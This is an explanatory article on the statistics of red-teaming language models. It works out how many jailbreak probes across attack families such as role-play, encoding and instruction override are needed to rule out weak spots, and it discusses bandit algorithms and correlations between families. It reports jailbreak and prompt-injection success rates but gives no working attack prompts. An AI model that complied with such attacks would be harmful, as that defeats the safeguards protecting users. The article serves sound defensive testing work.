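# Can correlations between attack families reduce the red-teaming tests needed to rule out weak spots?

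## What does it mean to rule out a weak spot?

Red teaming means attacking a system on its owner's behalf to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. Developers train large language models to refuse harmful requests, and red teams usually target those refusals. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply anyway. Many jailbreaks are variations on a few ideas, such as wrapping the request in role-play, encoding it, or trying to override the model's earlier instructions. An attack family is a group of attacks that work in a similar way. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel et al., 2026) uses a taxonomy that sorts single-prompt jailbreaks into 17 mechanisms under eight categories, so a red team with a list of about 20 families is close to current practice.

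Each test, or probe, tries one attack from one family once on one harmful request. A judge (a person or another model) decides whether the attack succeeded. The family's attack success rate is the share of probes that would succeed across the whole pool of attacks and requests from which the red team draws. The red team runs only a sample of these probes, so it has to infer the rate. Suppose it calls a family a weak spot if the true success rate is 5% or more.

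That 5% means little until the red team has settled what the judge should count. Maple and colleagues could not always reproduce the success rates in the original publications, and one reason they give is that researchers mean different things by success. For some it is enough that the model did not explicitly refuse. Others require a substantive attempt at an answer, or an answer that actually serves the harmful purpose. A family can easily be a weak spot by the loosest of these criteria and harmless by the strictest. (Judges also make mistakes: the language models that graded this benchmark tended to mark safe responses as unsafe.)

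The number of probes matters because each one costs money. Providers bill by the token, or word fragment. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) reports experiments with a library of 30 attacks, and its token counts work out to roughly 1,400 per attempt against OpenAI's GPT-5.2, or about 2,900 with a protective filter around the model. Judging the responses often costs more. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) call the cost and time of annotation a major bottleneck and note that practitioners often make do with 10 to 50 test cases.

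How the red team should use its probes depends on what it wants to claim. It may want to find a weak spot so that the developers can fix it, or it may want to issue an all-clear, the claim that every family on the list is below the threshold. Zhou and colleagues point out that one failure proves the model is not robust, whereas a model that passes a targeted set of tests may still have failures that nobody looked for. A lucky guess about where to look can end a search for weak spots after a handful of probes, but it can't establish an all-clear, because that claim also covers the families that looked unpromising.

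### Families as arms of a bandit

Statisticians call this kind of allocation problem a multi-armed bandit, a model they introduced to study clinical trials. An arm is an option with an unknown average payoff, and a pull is one trial of it. Here each attack family is an arm and each probe is a pull. The payoff is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails, so an arm's average payoff is the family's success rate.

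A red team wants a correct answer at the end of testing, whereas most bandit research concerns how to collect as much payoff as possible along the way. Degenne (2023), in *On the Existence of a Complexity in Fixed Budget Bandit Identification*, calls this kind of problem an identification task. Researchers study such tasks under two sets of rules. Under *fixed confidence*, the algorithm must keep its chance of a wrong answer below some level d, whatever the true rates are, and tries to use as few pulls as possible on average. Under *fixed budget*, the number of pulls is given in advance and the algorithm tries to minimize the chance of a wrong answer.

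A red team with a set number of probes has a fixed budget. But the number of probes a guarantee requires is easier to compare under fixed confidence, where we hold the error at 5% and count the probes. Another reason to prefer fixed confidence is technical: *Fundamental Limitations of Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification* (2026) proves that, when the task is to find the arm with the highest average among three or more, the fixed-budget setting has no single measure of difficulty that one algorithm could match on every problem. Switching loses little in practice, because *Fixed Budget is No Harder Than Fixed Confidence in Best-Arm Identification* (Balagopalan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a procedure for converting a fixed-confidence algorithm into a fixed-budget one that needs the same number of pulls, up to logarithmic factors.

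The most popular identification task is finding the best arm, which for a red team would mean finding the most effective attack family. Degenne describes two others that come closer to ruling out weak spots. In a *thresholding* task, the algorithm must label every arm as above or below a threshold, and a single wrong label makes the whole answer wrong. In a *positivity* task, it must decide only whether all arms are above a threshold or at least one is below it. Degenne suggests this as a model for checking that every component of a system meets a minimum standard. Giving a model the all-clear is a positivity task in which the tester must decide whether the model refuses at least 95% of the probes (strictly, more than 95%) in every family.

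### The zero-success rule

Ruling out a single attack family means showing, with a stated chance of error, that its success rate is below the threshold. To do this, the red team uses its data to compute an upper confidence limit on the success rate, with a method that sets the limit below the true rate in at most a fraction d of cases. If the limit is below the threshold, the family is ruled out.

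The calculation is simplest when every probe fails, and for a well-defended model that is the case of most interest. Suppose the family's true success rate is g. Each probe then fails with probability 1 − g, and n independent probes all fail with probability (1 − g)^n. If that number is small, a run of n failures would be a surprising thing to see from a family with rate g, and more surprising still from a family with a higher rate. So n straight failures rule out every rate of g or more, at error d, as soon as

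(1 − g)^n ≤ d, or equivalently n ≥ ln d / ln(1 − g).

With g and d both at 5%, the formula gives 58.4, so the red team needs 59 probes. If a family's rate is exactly 5%, the chance that no attack succeeds is 4.85% in 59 probes and 5.1% in 58. With a threshold of 1%, the red team needs 299 probes.

Other fields use the same limit. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive it for small drug trials in which no patient suffers the side effect of interest. In their example, a certain dose of a chemotherapy drug causes hearing loss in up to 31% of patients. If seven patients who also receive a protective treatment have no hearing loss, that is enough to conclude, at 90% confidence, that the treatment brings the rate below 31%. Nuclear engineers also use the number 59. Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided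 Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, explain that 59 runs of a simulation are enough for a "95/95" statement, because the chance that all 59 results fall below the 95th percentile is again 0.95^59. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes a shortcut that drug-safety staff use, the "rule of 3", which puts the upper limit at about 3/n after n patients and no events. For 59 probes, it gives 5.1%, while the exact value is 4.95%.

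Solving the formula for the success rate shows how little small audits can rule out. Ten clean probes rule out only success rates of 26% or more. Fifty clean probes, the top of the range that Zhou and colleagues mention, rule out rates of 5.8% or more, so they are slightly too few to clear even one family at the 5% threshold, let alone 20.

The formula also assumes that the probes are independent random draws from the pool that defines the family's success rate, and this condition is easy to break. The requests in the pool can differ in difficulty, as long as the red team picks one at random for each probe. But 59 attempts at one request provide evidence only about that request. Maple and colleagues repeatedly transformed 24 seed requests for each category of harm with different attacks, and they list this reuse among their reasons for not yet publishing each model's results by category.

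Setting d = 5% means that the procedure wrongly passes a weak family at most one time in 20. The chance that a family which passes is weak can be different, and to compute it the red team would also need to know how common weak families were to begin with.

### From one family to an all-clear

Testing 20 families with 59 probes each takes 1,180 probes. Because each of the 20 tests has a 5% chance of error, they may seem to need a correction for multiple testing. The standard method, the Bonferroni correction, makes each test stricter so that the 20 chances of error add up to 5%.

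An all-clear needs no correction. Berger (1980), in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, proved this for a buyer who accepts a product only if it meets several standards, such as an upholstery fabric that must be strong, colorfast and fire-resistant. The same proof applies here. If an all-clear would be false, at least one family is weak. The red team issues the all-clear only if every family passes, so any weak family would have to pass its own 59 probes, and the chance of that is at most 5%. Requiring the other 19 families to pass as well can only lower the chance of a false all-clear. This holds whether or not the families are independent.

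Berger also identifies the worst case for a false all-clear, in which one component just misses its standard while all the others are excellent. For the red team, this is one family with a success rate of exactly 5% and 19 families that never succeed. The chance of a false all-clear is then the full 4.85%. If two families had 5% success rates and their results were independent, the chance would fall to about 0.24%.

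The red team needs more probes if it wants to publish a list of the families it has ruled out and promise that the whole list is correct. This is half of Degenne's thresholding task. If all 20 families have a success rate of exactly 5%, the chance that at least one produces no successes in its 59 probes and ends up on the list is 63%. Separate guarantees that must all hold together therefore do need the correction. Dividing the 5% error among 20 families leaves 0.25% for each, which takes 117 probes per family and 2,340 in all, about twice as many as the all-clear.

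However, 1,180 probes are enough for an all-clear only if none of them succeeds. Under this plan, a single success in any family blocks the all-clear, even though one success in 59 probes (1.7%) is weak evidence of a weak spot. If every family had a true success rate of 0.1%, far below the 5% threshold, the red team would still have only a 31% chance of completing all 1,180 probes without a success. It can instead allow one success per family, which requires 93 probes in each, but it has to choose this rule before testing. If it starts with 59 probes and decides to continue to 93 only after seeing a success, the chance of passing a family with a true success rate of 5% rises to about 7.5%.

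At the token counts in *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming*, 1,180 tests use between 1.6 and 3.5 million tokens, which is not much for a developer. But a human judge who spends five minutes on each response would need 98 hours, and the work starts again whenever the developers change the model or its defenses.

### Why the threshold matters

Five percent is a convenient threshold for worked examples, but it is too high for safety because an attacker can try repeatedly. If an attack family has a 5% success rate, someone who makes 100 independent attempts gets through at least once with probability 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. Stricter thresholds help, but halving the threshold roughly doubles the number of tests needed.

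| Threshold | Probes per family, all failing | Probes for 20 families | Chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 1,180 | 99.4% |
| 1% | 299 | 5,980 | 63.4% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 59,900 | 9.5% |

The last column probably overstates what real attackers achieve, because real attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong prompt injection attacks, which hide instructions in material the model reads, succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts were independent, the rate would have reached 38% after ten and 99% after 100. For the later Claude Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface without safeguards, VentureBeat reports 17.8% at one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th, when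 independent attempts would almost certainly have succeeded. This is probably because targets differ, with some failing quickly and others resisting however often the attacker tries. Even so, in both cases a rate per attempt that looks tolerable gave a persistent attacker a better-than-even chance. A red team that takes such attackers seriously will want a threshold well under 5%, which will require several times 1,180 tests.

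### Can relations between families lower the bill?

For unrelated families, 1,180 probes is already close to the theoretical minimum. An obvious possible source of savings is that the families may be related. A model that resists role-play may do so because of a general robustness that also protects it against encoded requests. If so, a role-play probe that fails to break the model is also some evidence that it resists encoded requests, and the red team is collecting the same information more than once.

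There are bandit algorithms for this situation. In a *structured bandit*, the algorithm is given a relation between the arms, so pulling one arm also provides information about others. Degenne mentions a standard form, in which the averages of all the arms are the product of a known matrix and an unknown vector with few entries. In the extreme case of a single entry, 20 success rates would all follow from one unknown number. The red team could in principle estimate that number from a few families and calculate the other success rates.

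The question is whether relations between attack families can reduce the 1,180 probes without raising the chance of a false all-clear above 5%. Keeping that chance low enough is the hard part. A red team that is only looking for weak spots can use a doubtful relation, since a bad lead just wastes some probes. For an all-clear, the relation becomes part of the evidence. Berger's proof works because the weak family has to pass 59 probes of its own. If the red team instead infers a family's success rate from the results of another, a weak family might face no probes at all, and its all-clear would then depend entirely on the assumed relation.

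## How many probes does it take if families are unrelated?

If the red team knows of no relation between its 20 families, a probe of one family provides no evidence about the others. The red team can still save probes by choosing each one based on the results so far, for example by returning to a family in which an attack has just succeeded. How much this saves depends on whether any family is weak, because the red team can stop as soon as it has shown that one is, but otherwise needs enough evidence on all 20.

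Kaufmann, Koolen and Garivier (2018), in *Sequential Test for the Lowest Mean*, calculated the minimum number of tests in both cases. They test whether the lowest of several unknown averages is below a threshold, for example to certify that every machine in a batch is reliable enough. A red team can count refusals and test whether the lowest refusal rate is below 95%, which means the highest attack success rate is above 5%.

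### A lower bound on the number of probes

The minimum depends on how much the red team learns from one probe. If a family's true success rate is x, each probe provides, on average, some evidence against any other rate y. The usual measure of this evidence is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. To calculate it, take the logarithm of how much more probable a result is under x than under y, and average this over the results that x produces. For an attack that either succeeds or fails, the formula is

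d(x, y) = x ln(x/y) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − y)).

The divergence is zero when the two rates are equal and grows as they move apart. It is 0.025 between 1% and 5%, and 0.140 between 20% and 5%.

Let δ be the acceptable chance of a wrong answer (the letter d now belongs to the divergence). The algorithm has to respect this limit in both directions, since a red team could trivially avoid false all-clears by never issuing one. Any such algorithm needs, on average, at least

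C / d(highest rate, 5%) probes if some family is weak, and

C × [1/d(rate 1, 5%) + … + 1/d(rate 20, 5%)] probes if none is,

where C = (1 − 2δ) ln((1 − δ)/δ). At δ = 5%, C is 2.65. At δ = 1% it is 4.50, so the extra certainty costs 70% more probes.

The second formula is a sum because each family needs its own probes when none is weak. To show this, the proof compares a model with no weak family to a second model that is identical except that one family's rate is just over 5%. The right answers for the two models differ, so the algorithm must tell them apart, and only probes of that family can help. That family therefore needs C / d(rate, 5%) probes of its own, and the same argument applies to each of the other 19. If the first model does have a weak family, the second must have none. Probes of any weak family then help to tell the models apart, and the plan that needs the fewest probes uses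 them all on the worst family.

| True success rate | d(rate, 5%) | Minimum for one family | Minimum for a correct answer if all 20 families have this rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0513 | 52 | 1,030 |
| 1% | 0.0247 | 107 | 2,140 |
| 2% | 0.0121 | 218 | 4,360 |
| 3% | 0.0049 | 543 | 10,900 |
| 4% | 0.0011 | 2,350 | 47,000 |
| 10% | 0.0207 | 128 | 128 |
| 20% | 0.1398 | 19 | 19 |

A red team that already knows which family to test needs about 19 probes to identify a family with a 20% success rate as a weak spot. Nineteen probes of that family produce about four successes on average, while the same number of probes of a family with a 5% rate would produce four or more only 1.3% of the time.

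If attacks from each of 20 families succeed 1% of the time, clearing all 20 families takes at least 2,140 probes. The zero-success rule uses only 1,180, but it clears the families only if no probe succeeds. At a 1% success rate, 1,180 probes should produce about 12 successes, and the chance of none is less than one in 100,000. If the attacks never succeed, the minimum is about 1,030 probes, so the zero-success rule is within 15% of the best possible.

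An actual test of the 1% families may need far more than 2,140 probes. If the red team fixes the number of probes in advance, it could run 286 from each family, 5,720 in total, and pass a family if at most eight succeed. This keeps the chance of a false all-clear just under 5%, and if all the rates are 1%, the model gets an all-clear about 95% of the time. An algorithm that can stop early on families with clear results may come closer to the minimum.

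Families with success rates just under the threshold account for most of the probes. If 19 families have a 1% success rate and one has 4%, the minimum is about 4,390 probes, and more than half of them go to the 4% family. Adaptive allocation helps a lot here, even when the result is an all-clear, because a red team that kept dividing its probes equally until it had cleared the 4% family would need about 47,000.

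### The cost of finding the weak family

The figure of 19 probes does not include the search for a weak family. Kaufmann and colleagues prove that any algorithm that treats the families alike must probe each one a minimum number of times, even when one is weak. With 20 families, however, their formula gives a positive minimum only if δ is below 1 in 16,000, so it gives no useful minimum for the search when δ is 5%.

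Suppose one of 20 families has a 20% success rate, the other 19 never succeed, and the red team picks a family at random for each probe. The first success will take 100 probes on average. If five families have a 20% rate, it will take only 20. *The True Sample Complexity of Identifying Good Arms* (Katz-Samuels and Jamieson, 2019) proves more generally that finding one arm (here, a family) above a threshold takes a number of pulls (probes) proportional to n/m, where n is the number of arms and m is the number above the threshold.

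In *Closing the Gap on the Sample Complexity of 1-Identification*, Li and Cheung (2026) add the probes needed to find a weak family to those needed to confirm it. If a red team will settle for any of the j worst weak families, it may have to confirm one as mild as the j-th worst. Confirmation then takes about ln(1/δ) probes divided by the square of that family's distance from the threshold. The number of search probes is a sum over all the families, divided by j. A larger j therefore reduces the search probes but increases the confirmation probes, and the best algorithm gets close to the lowest total over all j. Only the number of confirmation probes depends on δ, so a red team that wants more certainty does not have to repeat the search.

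This trade-off disappears when no arm is above the threshold. Li and Cheung report that the number of probes needed in this case was already well understood. It is again a sum over every arm, multiplied by ln(1/δ).

### Choosing which family to probe next

An algorithm needs a rule for stopping as well as a rule for choosing the next family. The simplest stopping rule that Kaufmann and colleagues consider treats each family separately and ends the test when one family's success rate is clearly above the threshold or every family's is clearly below it. They set the confidence limits so that the answer is reliable however the algorithm chooses families. A poor choice can waste probes, but it can't raise the chance of a false all-clear above δ.

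Kaufmann and colleagues compare three rules for choosing which family to probe next. The first computes an upper confidence limit on each family's success rate and always probes the family with the highest limit. This suits an all-clear, which requires the highest limit to fall below 5%. They prove that, in this case, the rule reaches the minimum number of probes as δ approaches zero.

If there is a weak family, the same rule wastes probes by repeatedly returning to healthy families that no longer matter. Each probe of the weak family tends to lower its upper limit, until a healthy family with fewer probes has a higher limit and is probed next. In the paper's simplified Gaussian version, with one family at 20% and 19 at 1%, at least 79% of the probes would go to the healthy families when δ is small.

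The second rule is Thompson sampling, a Bayesian method. It keeps a probability distribution over each family's success rate, draws one random value from each distribution, and probes the family with the highest draw. As results come in, it sends almost all its probes to the family with the highest success rate. This is ideal if that family is a weak spot. But if its rate is 3% and the others are lower, Thompson sampling keeps probing it long after the red team could have ruled it out, even though the other families are the ones that still need testing.

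Kaufmann and colleagues' own rule, Murphy sampling, changes one step of Thompson sampling. The name comes from Murphy's law, because the algorithm always assumes that a weak spot exists:

1. Draw a random success rate for each family from its current distribution.
2. If all the draws are below 5%, discard them and draw again.
3. Probe the family with the highest draw.
4. Update that family's distribution and start over.

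If there is a weak family, the algorithm soon discards hardly any draws and behaves like Thompson sampling. If there is none, it keeps a set of draws only when some family's draw exceeds 5% by chance, which happens most often for the family with the least evidence against a high rate. Suppose two families have had no successes, one after 50 probes and the other after 100. Starting from a uniform distribution, the chance of a draw above 5% is 7.3% for the first and 0.56% for the second, so the first is about 13 times as likely to get the next probe. Kaufmann and colleagues prove that the shares of probes converge to the ideal ones in both cases, and nobody has to specify in advance which case applies.

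The paper's experiments used simulated Gaussian arms. With ten arms spread evenly on both sides of the threshold, Murphy sampling needed fewer pulls than the confidence-bound rule under every stopping rule tested. With five arms that were all on the safe side, the two performed about equally well, and Thompson sampling did far worse than either. The algorithms never gave a wrong answer in these experiments, which suggests that the stopping rules were stricter than necessary. At δ = 5%, the paper's formula for yes/no outcomes requires a red team to run about 340 probes without a success to clear a family, compared with 59 under the zero-success rule. Most of the extra probes are needed because the formula allows the team to check the results after every probe and stop at any time.

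Kaufmann and colleagues also found a way to detect that a weak spot exists with fewer probes, but it doesn't help rule weak spots out. If the average success rate over several families is above 5%, at least one of them must be above 5%, even if the red team can't tell which. So the algorithm can pool the results of all the families that look weak and stop earlier. But an average below 5% doesn't mean every family is below 5%. Twenty families could average 1% because 19 never succeed and one succeeds 20% of the time.

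### Allowing a gray zone

*A Bad Arm Existence Checking Problem* (Tabata, Nakamura and colleagues, 2019) studies almost the same task. Its motivating example is cancer diagnosis with an imaging method that takes 1 to 10 seconds per point, on images of 10,000 points or more. The doctor can stop at the first point that is clearly cancerous but has to check every point to declare the tissue healthy.

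They use two thresholds instead of one. An arm is bad if its average is at or above the upper threshold and good if it is below the lower one, and either answer is acceptable if the worst arm lies between them. With a single threshold at 5%, a family with a success rate of 4.9% would need about 250,000 probes. But if the red team accepts either answer between 3% and 5%, the minimum for any family that counts as safe is at most 543 probes.

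Their algorithm drops each arm once it rules that arm out, and stops when it finds a bad one. If no arm is bad, any of the K arms could cause a false alarm, so the test for declaring an arm bad can use an error probability of only δ/K. The test for ruling out an arm can use the full δ, for the same reason that an all-clear needs no correction for multiple testing.

In simulations with 100 arms, thresholds of 10% and 30% and a permitted error of 1%, the algorithm needed on average

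- 11,650 pulls when no arm was above the middle of the gray zone,
- 920 when one was, and
- 50 when 25 were.

Tabata and colleagues also compared three rules for choosing the next arm, using 20 averages based on real click rates for online advertisements. When there was no bad arm, all three rules needed exactly the same number of pulls, about 151,000, because the algorithm had to rule out every arm regardless of order. Since the algorithm drops each arm once it is ruled out, no rule can keep probing a family that has already been cleared, as Thompson sampling can when no family is weak.

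A red team should not use this algorithm unchanged. Its confidence limits rely on an inequality that allows for as much random variation as a fair coin produces, whereas attacks that succeed 1% of the time vary much less. With 20 families, thresholds of 3% and 5% and an error of 5%, the algorithm would rule out a family only after 2,908 probes without a success. The gray zone would work just as well with limits based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

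### Working with a fixed budget

Locatelli, Gutzeit and Carpentier (2016), in *An optimal algorithm for the Thresholding Bandit Problem*, propose a fixed-budget algorithm for the thresholding task, in which every label has to be right. After pulling each arm once, their algorithm always pulls the arm with the smallest value of

√(pulls so far) × (observed distance from the threshold + ε),

where ε is a tolerance for arms too close to the threshold to matter. This favors arms that have had few pulls or look close to the threshold. For T pulls of K arms with yes/no outcomes, the chance of any wrong label is at most

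exp(−T/(16H) + 2 ln((ln T + 1)K)),

where H is the sum over all arms of 1/(distance from the threshold + ε)². Locatelli and colleagues also show that no algorithm can improve on this by more than constant factors in the exponent and terms that matter little when T is large.

The formula's constant factors are too large for a red team to use it to set a budget. For 20 families, each with a 1% success rate, and ε = 0, H is 12,500, and the formula guarantees an error below 5% only after about 2.9 million probes. The formula does show how the difficulty depends on the distances from the threshold.

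Tao, Blanco and colleagues (2019), in *Thresholding Bandit with Optimal Aggregate Regret*, instead minimize the expected number of wrong labels. Their algorithm pulls the arm with the smallest value of α × pulls × (observed distance)² + ½ ln(pulls), where α is a tuning constant. The expected number of wrong labels is at most a constant times the sum of exp(−λΔ²/10) over all arms, where Δ is an arm's distance from the threshold and λ is roughly the number of pulls the arm would get if the algorithm knew all the distances and divided a fixed fraction of the budget optimally. Tao and colleagues show that dividing the budget equally can take on the order of K times as many pulls to do as well. Their algorithm suits a red team that wants a mostly correct list of weak and safe families. It is less suitable for an all-clear, which a single weak family makes false, because minimizing the expected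 number of errors may mean giving up on a family near the threshold.

When the number of probes is fixed, it is hard to improve on equal division for the yes/no question. Degenne compares algorithms with the best division of probes that someone could have chosen with hindsight. If one family is weak, that division gives it nearly all the probes, while equal division gives it only one in K, so equal division can need up to K times as many probes. Degenne proves that no algorithm has a smaller worst-case factor. An adaptive rule may still do much better on a particular model, but that isn't guaranteed for every model.

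*An Anytime Algorithm for Good Arm Identification* (2023) presents a more flexible algorithm, which can return an arm above the threshold, or "none", at any moment. A red team that runs out of money could use that result to decide where to look next. But a result of "none" rules out weak spots only if the evidence also meets a stopping rule with a set level of confidence.

An adaptive algorithm can therefore move probes from easy families to hard ones, but it can't give an all-clear without probing every family. The proof relies on cases where one family's success rate rises above 5% while the other 19 stay the same. If the red team knew that the families' rates rise and fall together, it could rule out some of these cases, and the minimum number of probes might be lower.

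## How can one family's results put a ceiling on another's?

Suppose encoding rarely works on a harmful request where role-play fails. If thorough testing then shows that a model resists almost all role-play attacks, the model can't be very vulnerable to encoding either.

Gupta, Joshi and Yağan (2021) built an algorithm on relations of this kind in *Best-Arm Identification in Correlated Multi-Armed Bandits*. In their main example, the arms are versions of an ad, and each visitor sees one. Someone who likes one tennis-themed version will probably like another, so a visitor's response to the first is evidence about how they would have responded to the second. In red teaming, a harmful request corresponds to the visitor, and the attack families the red team could try on it correspond to the ads.

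### Pseudo-rewards

The algorithm receives the relation between arms as a table of *pseudo-rewards*. If a pull of arm A gives the result r, the pseudo-reward of arm B is a known ceiling on B's expected result, given that A's result was r:

E[result of B | result of A = r] ≤ s(r).

A probe has only two possible results, so the red team needs two numbers for each pair of families, A and B. The first, s(1), is a ceiling on B's success rate over the requests where A succeeds, and the second, s(0), is a ceiling over the requests where A fails. If the red team knows nothing about one of these cases, it enters 1, which is always a correct ceiling. If every entry in the table is 1, the problem reduces to an ordinary bandit.

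If A's success rate is a, then A succeeds on a share a of the requests and fails on the rest, so

B's success rate ≤ s(1) × a + s(0) × (1 − a).

The red team can estimate the right-hand side from probes of A alone. It doesn't need to try A and B on the same request during the test, but it must draw A's requests at random from the same pool used to define B's success rate.

Gupta and colleagues suggest getting pseudo-rewards from experts, or from a pilot survey in which every participant responds to all the arms. A survey gives only estimates, so they add a margin. Two of their methods for adding it work badly when successes are rare. One adds the standard deviation of the results to their average. If encoding succeeded on 2% of the requests where role-play failed, the standard deviation would be 14 percentage points and the ceiling 16%, too high to ever show that encoding is below a 5% threshold.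 The other takes a ceiling that holds with a given confidence and assumes a 100% success rate otherwise. A 2% ceiling that holds with 95% confidence becomes 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 100% = 6.9%, which is also too high. At 99% confidence it becomes 2.98%, which is low enough for a red team to use.

### From a hidden cause to known ceilings

Pseudo-rewards first appeared in a narrower model, in *Correlated Multi-armed Bandits with a Latent Random Source* (Gupta, Joshi and Yağan, 2018). The model assumes that each arm's result is a function of a hidden variable X, which takes a new random value at every pull. For an ad, X could be the customer's economic situation. The tester knows the function for every arm, but not how common each value of X is. A result from one arm narrows down the values X could have had on that pull, and another arm's pseudo-reward is the highest reward it could have given under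 any of the remaining values.

In the paper's example, X has three possible values. Arm 1 gives a reward of 1 for the first value and 2 for the other two, while arm 2 gives 1.5, 0 and 1.5. Ten pulls of arm 1 give three 1s and seven 2s, an average of 1.7. Arm 2 would have given 1.5 each time arm 1 gave 1, and either 0 or 1.5 each time arm 1 gave 2. Its average would have been at most 1.5, so there is no reason to pull it unless later results bring arm 1's average down.

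The 2018 algorithm, C-UCB, repeats this reasoning in every round. It takes the arm with the most pulls, sets aside every other arm whose average pseudo-reward is below that arm's average payoff, and runs a standard algorithm on the rest.

A maximum over all possible values of X is nearly useless to a red team. After a failed role-play attack, X could be any of the requests on which role-play fails, and if encoding would succeed on even one of them, encoding's pseudo-reward is 1. *Multi-Armed Bandits with Correlated Arms* (Gupta, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2019) avoids this problem by putting the ceiling on the average result instead of the largest possible one. It also does not require modeling a hidden variable, and it shows how to extend any classical bandit algorithm in the same way.

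A drawback of the change is that an average, unlike a maximum, depends on the mix of requests. Suppose role-play fails on two kinds of request, and encoding succeeds on 1% of the first kind and 20% of the second. If the second kind makes up 5% of these requests, encoding succeeds on 1.95% of them, and a 2% ceiling is correct. If the second kind makes up 25%, encoding succeeds on 5.75%, and the ceiling is too low. In the 2021 paper, Gupta and colleagues argue that correlations in people's choices are likely to stay the same across populations with different compositions. That may be reasonable for ads, but a red team that applies a ceiling from one set of requests to another has to check that the mix is similar.

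In all of these models, the cause that links the arms changes from pull to pull, as requests do. The tested model's general robustness, however, is a cause that stays the same throughout the test.

### How C-LUCB works

The 2018 and 2019 algorithms are designed to collect as much payoff as possible. The 2021 algorithm, C-LUCB, instead identifies the best arm with a guaranteed level of confidence. It extends LUCB, which computes a lower and an upper confidence bound for every arm. In each round, LUCB pulls the arm with the highest average so far and whichever other arm has the highest upper bound. It stops when the leading arm's lower bound is above every other arm's upper bound.

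C-LUCB adds borrowed upper limits:

1. After each pull of an arm, it looks up the pseudo-rewards of all the other arms for that result. For every pair of arms, it stores the average of the pseudo-rewards so far.
2. It adds a margin for sampling error to each average. The margin depends on how often it has pulled the arm that supplied the results. With K arms, every arm now has K upper limits, one from its own pulls and K − 1 borrowed from the others, and the algorithm uses the lowest.
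3. It pulls two of the arms still in contention, choosing those with the highest upper limits. Because these limits include the borrowed ones, it avoids an arm that looks poor in light of another arm's results.
4. It eliminates an arm when the arm's lowest upper limit is below the lower limit of some other arm in contention.
5. It stops when one arm is left.

(Step 3 uses a slightly different margin from step 4, which makes the number of pulls easier to analyze.)

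Suppose s(0) is 2%, s(1) is 100%, and three of 200 role-play probes succeeded. Encoding's average pseudo-reward is then (3 × 100% + 197 × 2%)/200, or 3.47%. The red team can use this as an estimated ceiling on encoding's success rate, based on role-play results alone, before running any encoding probes.

Gupta and colleagues prove that C-LUCB returns the best arm with probability at least 1 − δ, as long as the pseudo-rewards are correct ceilings. The guarantee holds however loose the ceilings are, although looser ones require more pulls. A ceiling that is too low can make the algorithm return the wrong arm.

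### Competitive arms

C-LUCB saves more pulls when it can eliminate more arms using limits inferred from other arms' results. Gupta and colleagues call an arm *non-competitive* if its expected pseudo-reward, computed from the best arm's results, is below the average payoff of the second-best arm. All other arms are competitive, and these always include the best two. The competitive arms aren't known in advance, but the algorithm can eliminate all the non-competitive ones after enough pulls of the best arm.

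Let Δ be the difference between an arm's average payoff and the best arm's (for the best arm itself, the difference from the second-best). LUCB needs at most

the sum over all K arms of (2ζ/Δ²) × ln(K ln(1/Δ²)/δ)

pulls with probability 1 − δ, where ζ is a constant that depends on the confidence limits. For C-LUCB, the expected number of pulls, provided that all the confidence limits hold, is at most

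the sum over the competitive arms of (2ζ/Δ²) × ln(2K ln(1/Δ²)/δ)

plus a term that stays bounded as δ approaches zero. The extra 2 inside the logarithm is there because C-LUCB has more limits to keep valid at once and makes each a little wider. So if only four of 20 arms are competitive, extra certainty costs about as much as it would with four arms.

At a δ of 5%, the bound proves much less than this suggests, because the leftover term can be very large. With 20 arms and a gap of five percentage points between the best two, it exceeds 150 million pulls. The algorithm would surely use far fewer, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their bound depends too heavily on the number of arms. With a bound this loose, the evidence for savings at ordinary confidence levels has to come from experiments.

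### Experiments with film and book ratings

Gupta and colleagues tested C-LUCB on MovieLens, a collection of a million ratings, from 1 to 5, that 6,040 users gave to 3,883 films. The task was to find the most popular of 18 genres with 99% confidence. They put the ratings of the most active users in one half of the data and used that half to calculate the pseudo-rewards. Each pseudo-reward was the average rating of one genre among users who had given another genre a certain rating. They then replaced a random share of the pseudo-rewards with 5, the highest rating, to imitate gaps in the tester's knowledge, and ran the algorithms on the other half of the users.

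With 20% of the entries replaced, C-LUCB needed 39,278 samples on average over ten runs, 36% fewer than the 61,175 LUCB needed. A variant with a different rule for choosing arms needed 36,314. When Gupta and colleagues replaced all the entries, which left no information about correlations, C-LUCB did slightly worse than LUCB because its limits are wider.

They also looked for the most popular of 25 poetry books on Goodreads, a site where readers rate books. This time they added a safety buffer of 0.1 to every pseudo-reward and replaced either 10% or 40% of the entries. C-LUCB again needed fewer samples than the standard algorithms at both settings.

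A saving of a third is useful but modest, and better confidence limits saved more. In the same MovieLens task, replacing an older formula for the limits with the tightest one available cut LUCB's samples from 219,510 to 62,533. The proof requires the pseudo-rewards to be ceilings, but in the MovieLens experiment they were plain averages from the training half, with no buffer, so some were probably too low for the test users. Recommending the second-best genre does little harm, but when the goal is an all-clear, a ceiling that is slightly too low can hide a weak spot.

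Buffers make this mistake less likely, but they also reduce the number of tests saved. *Multi-Armed Bandits with Correlated Arms* reports an experiment with 50 films in which a buffer of 0.1 left six films competitive, one of 0.4 left 24, and one of 0.6 left 39.

### From the best arm to an all-clear

C-LUCB can't rule out weak spots, because it looks for the most successful attack family whether or not that family is a weak spot. This would waste probes on a well-defended model. If one family succeeds 0.2% of the time and the others 0.1%, the algorithm has to keep testing until it can distinguish that family from the rest, although all of them are far below the threshold.

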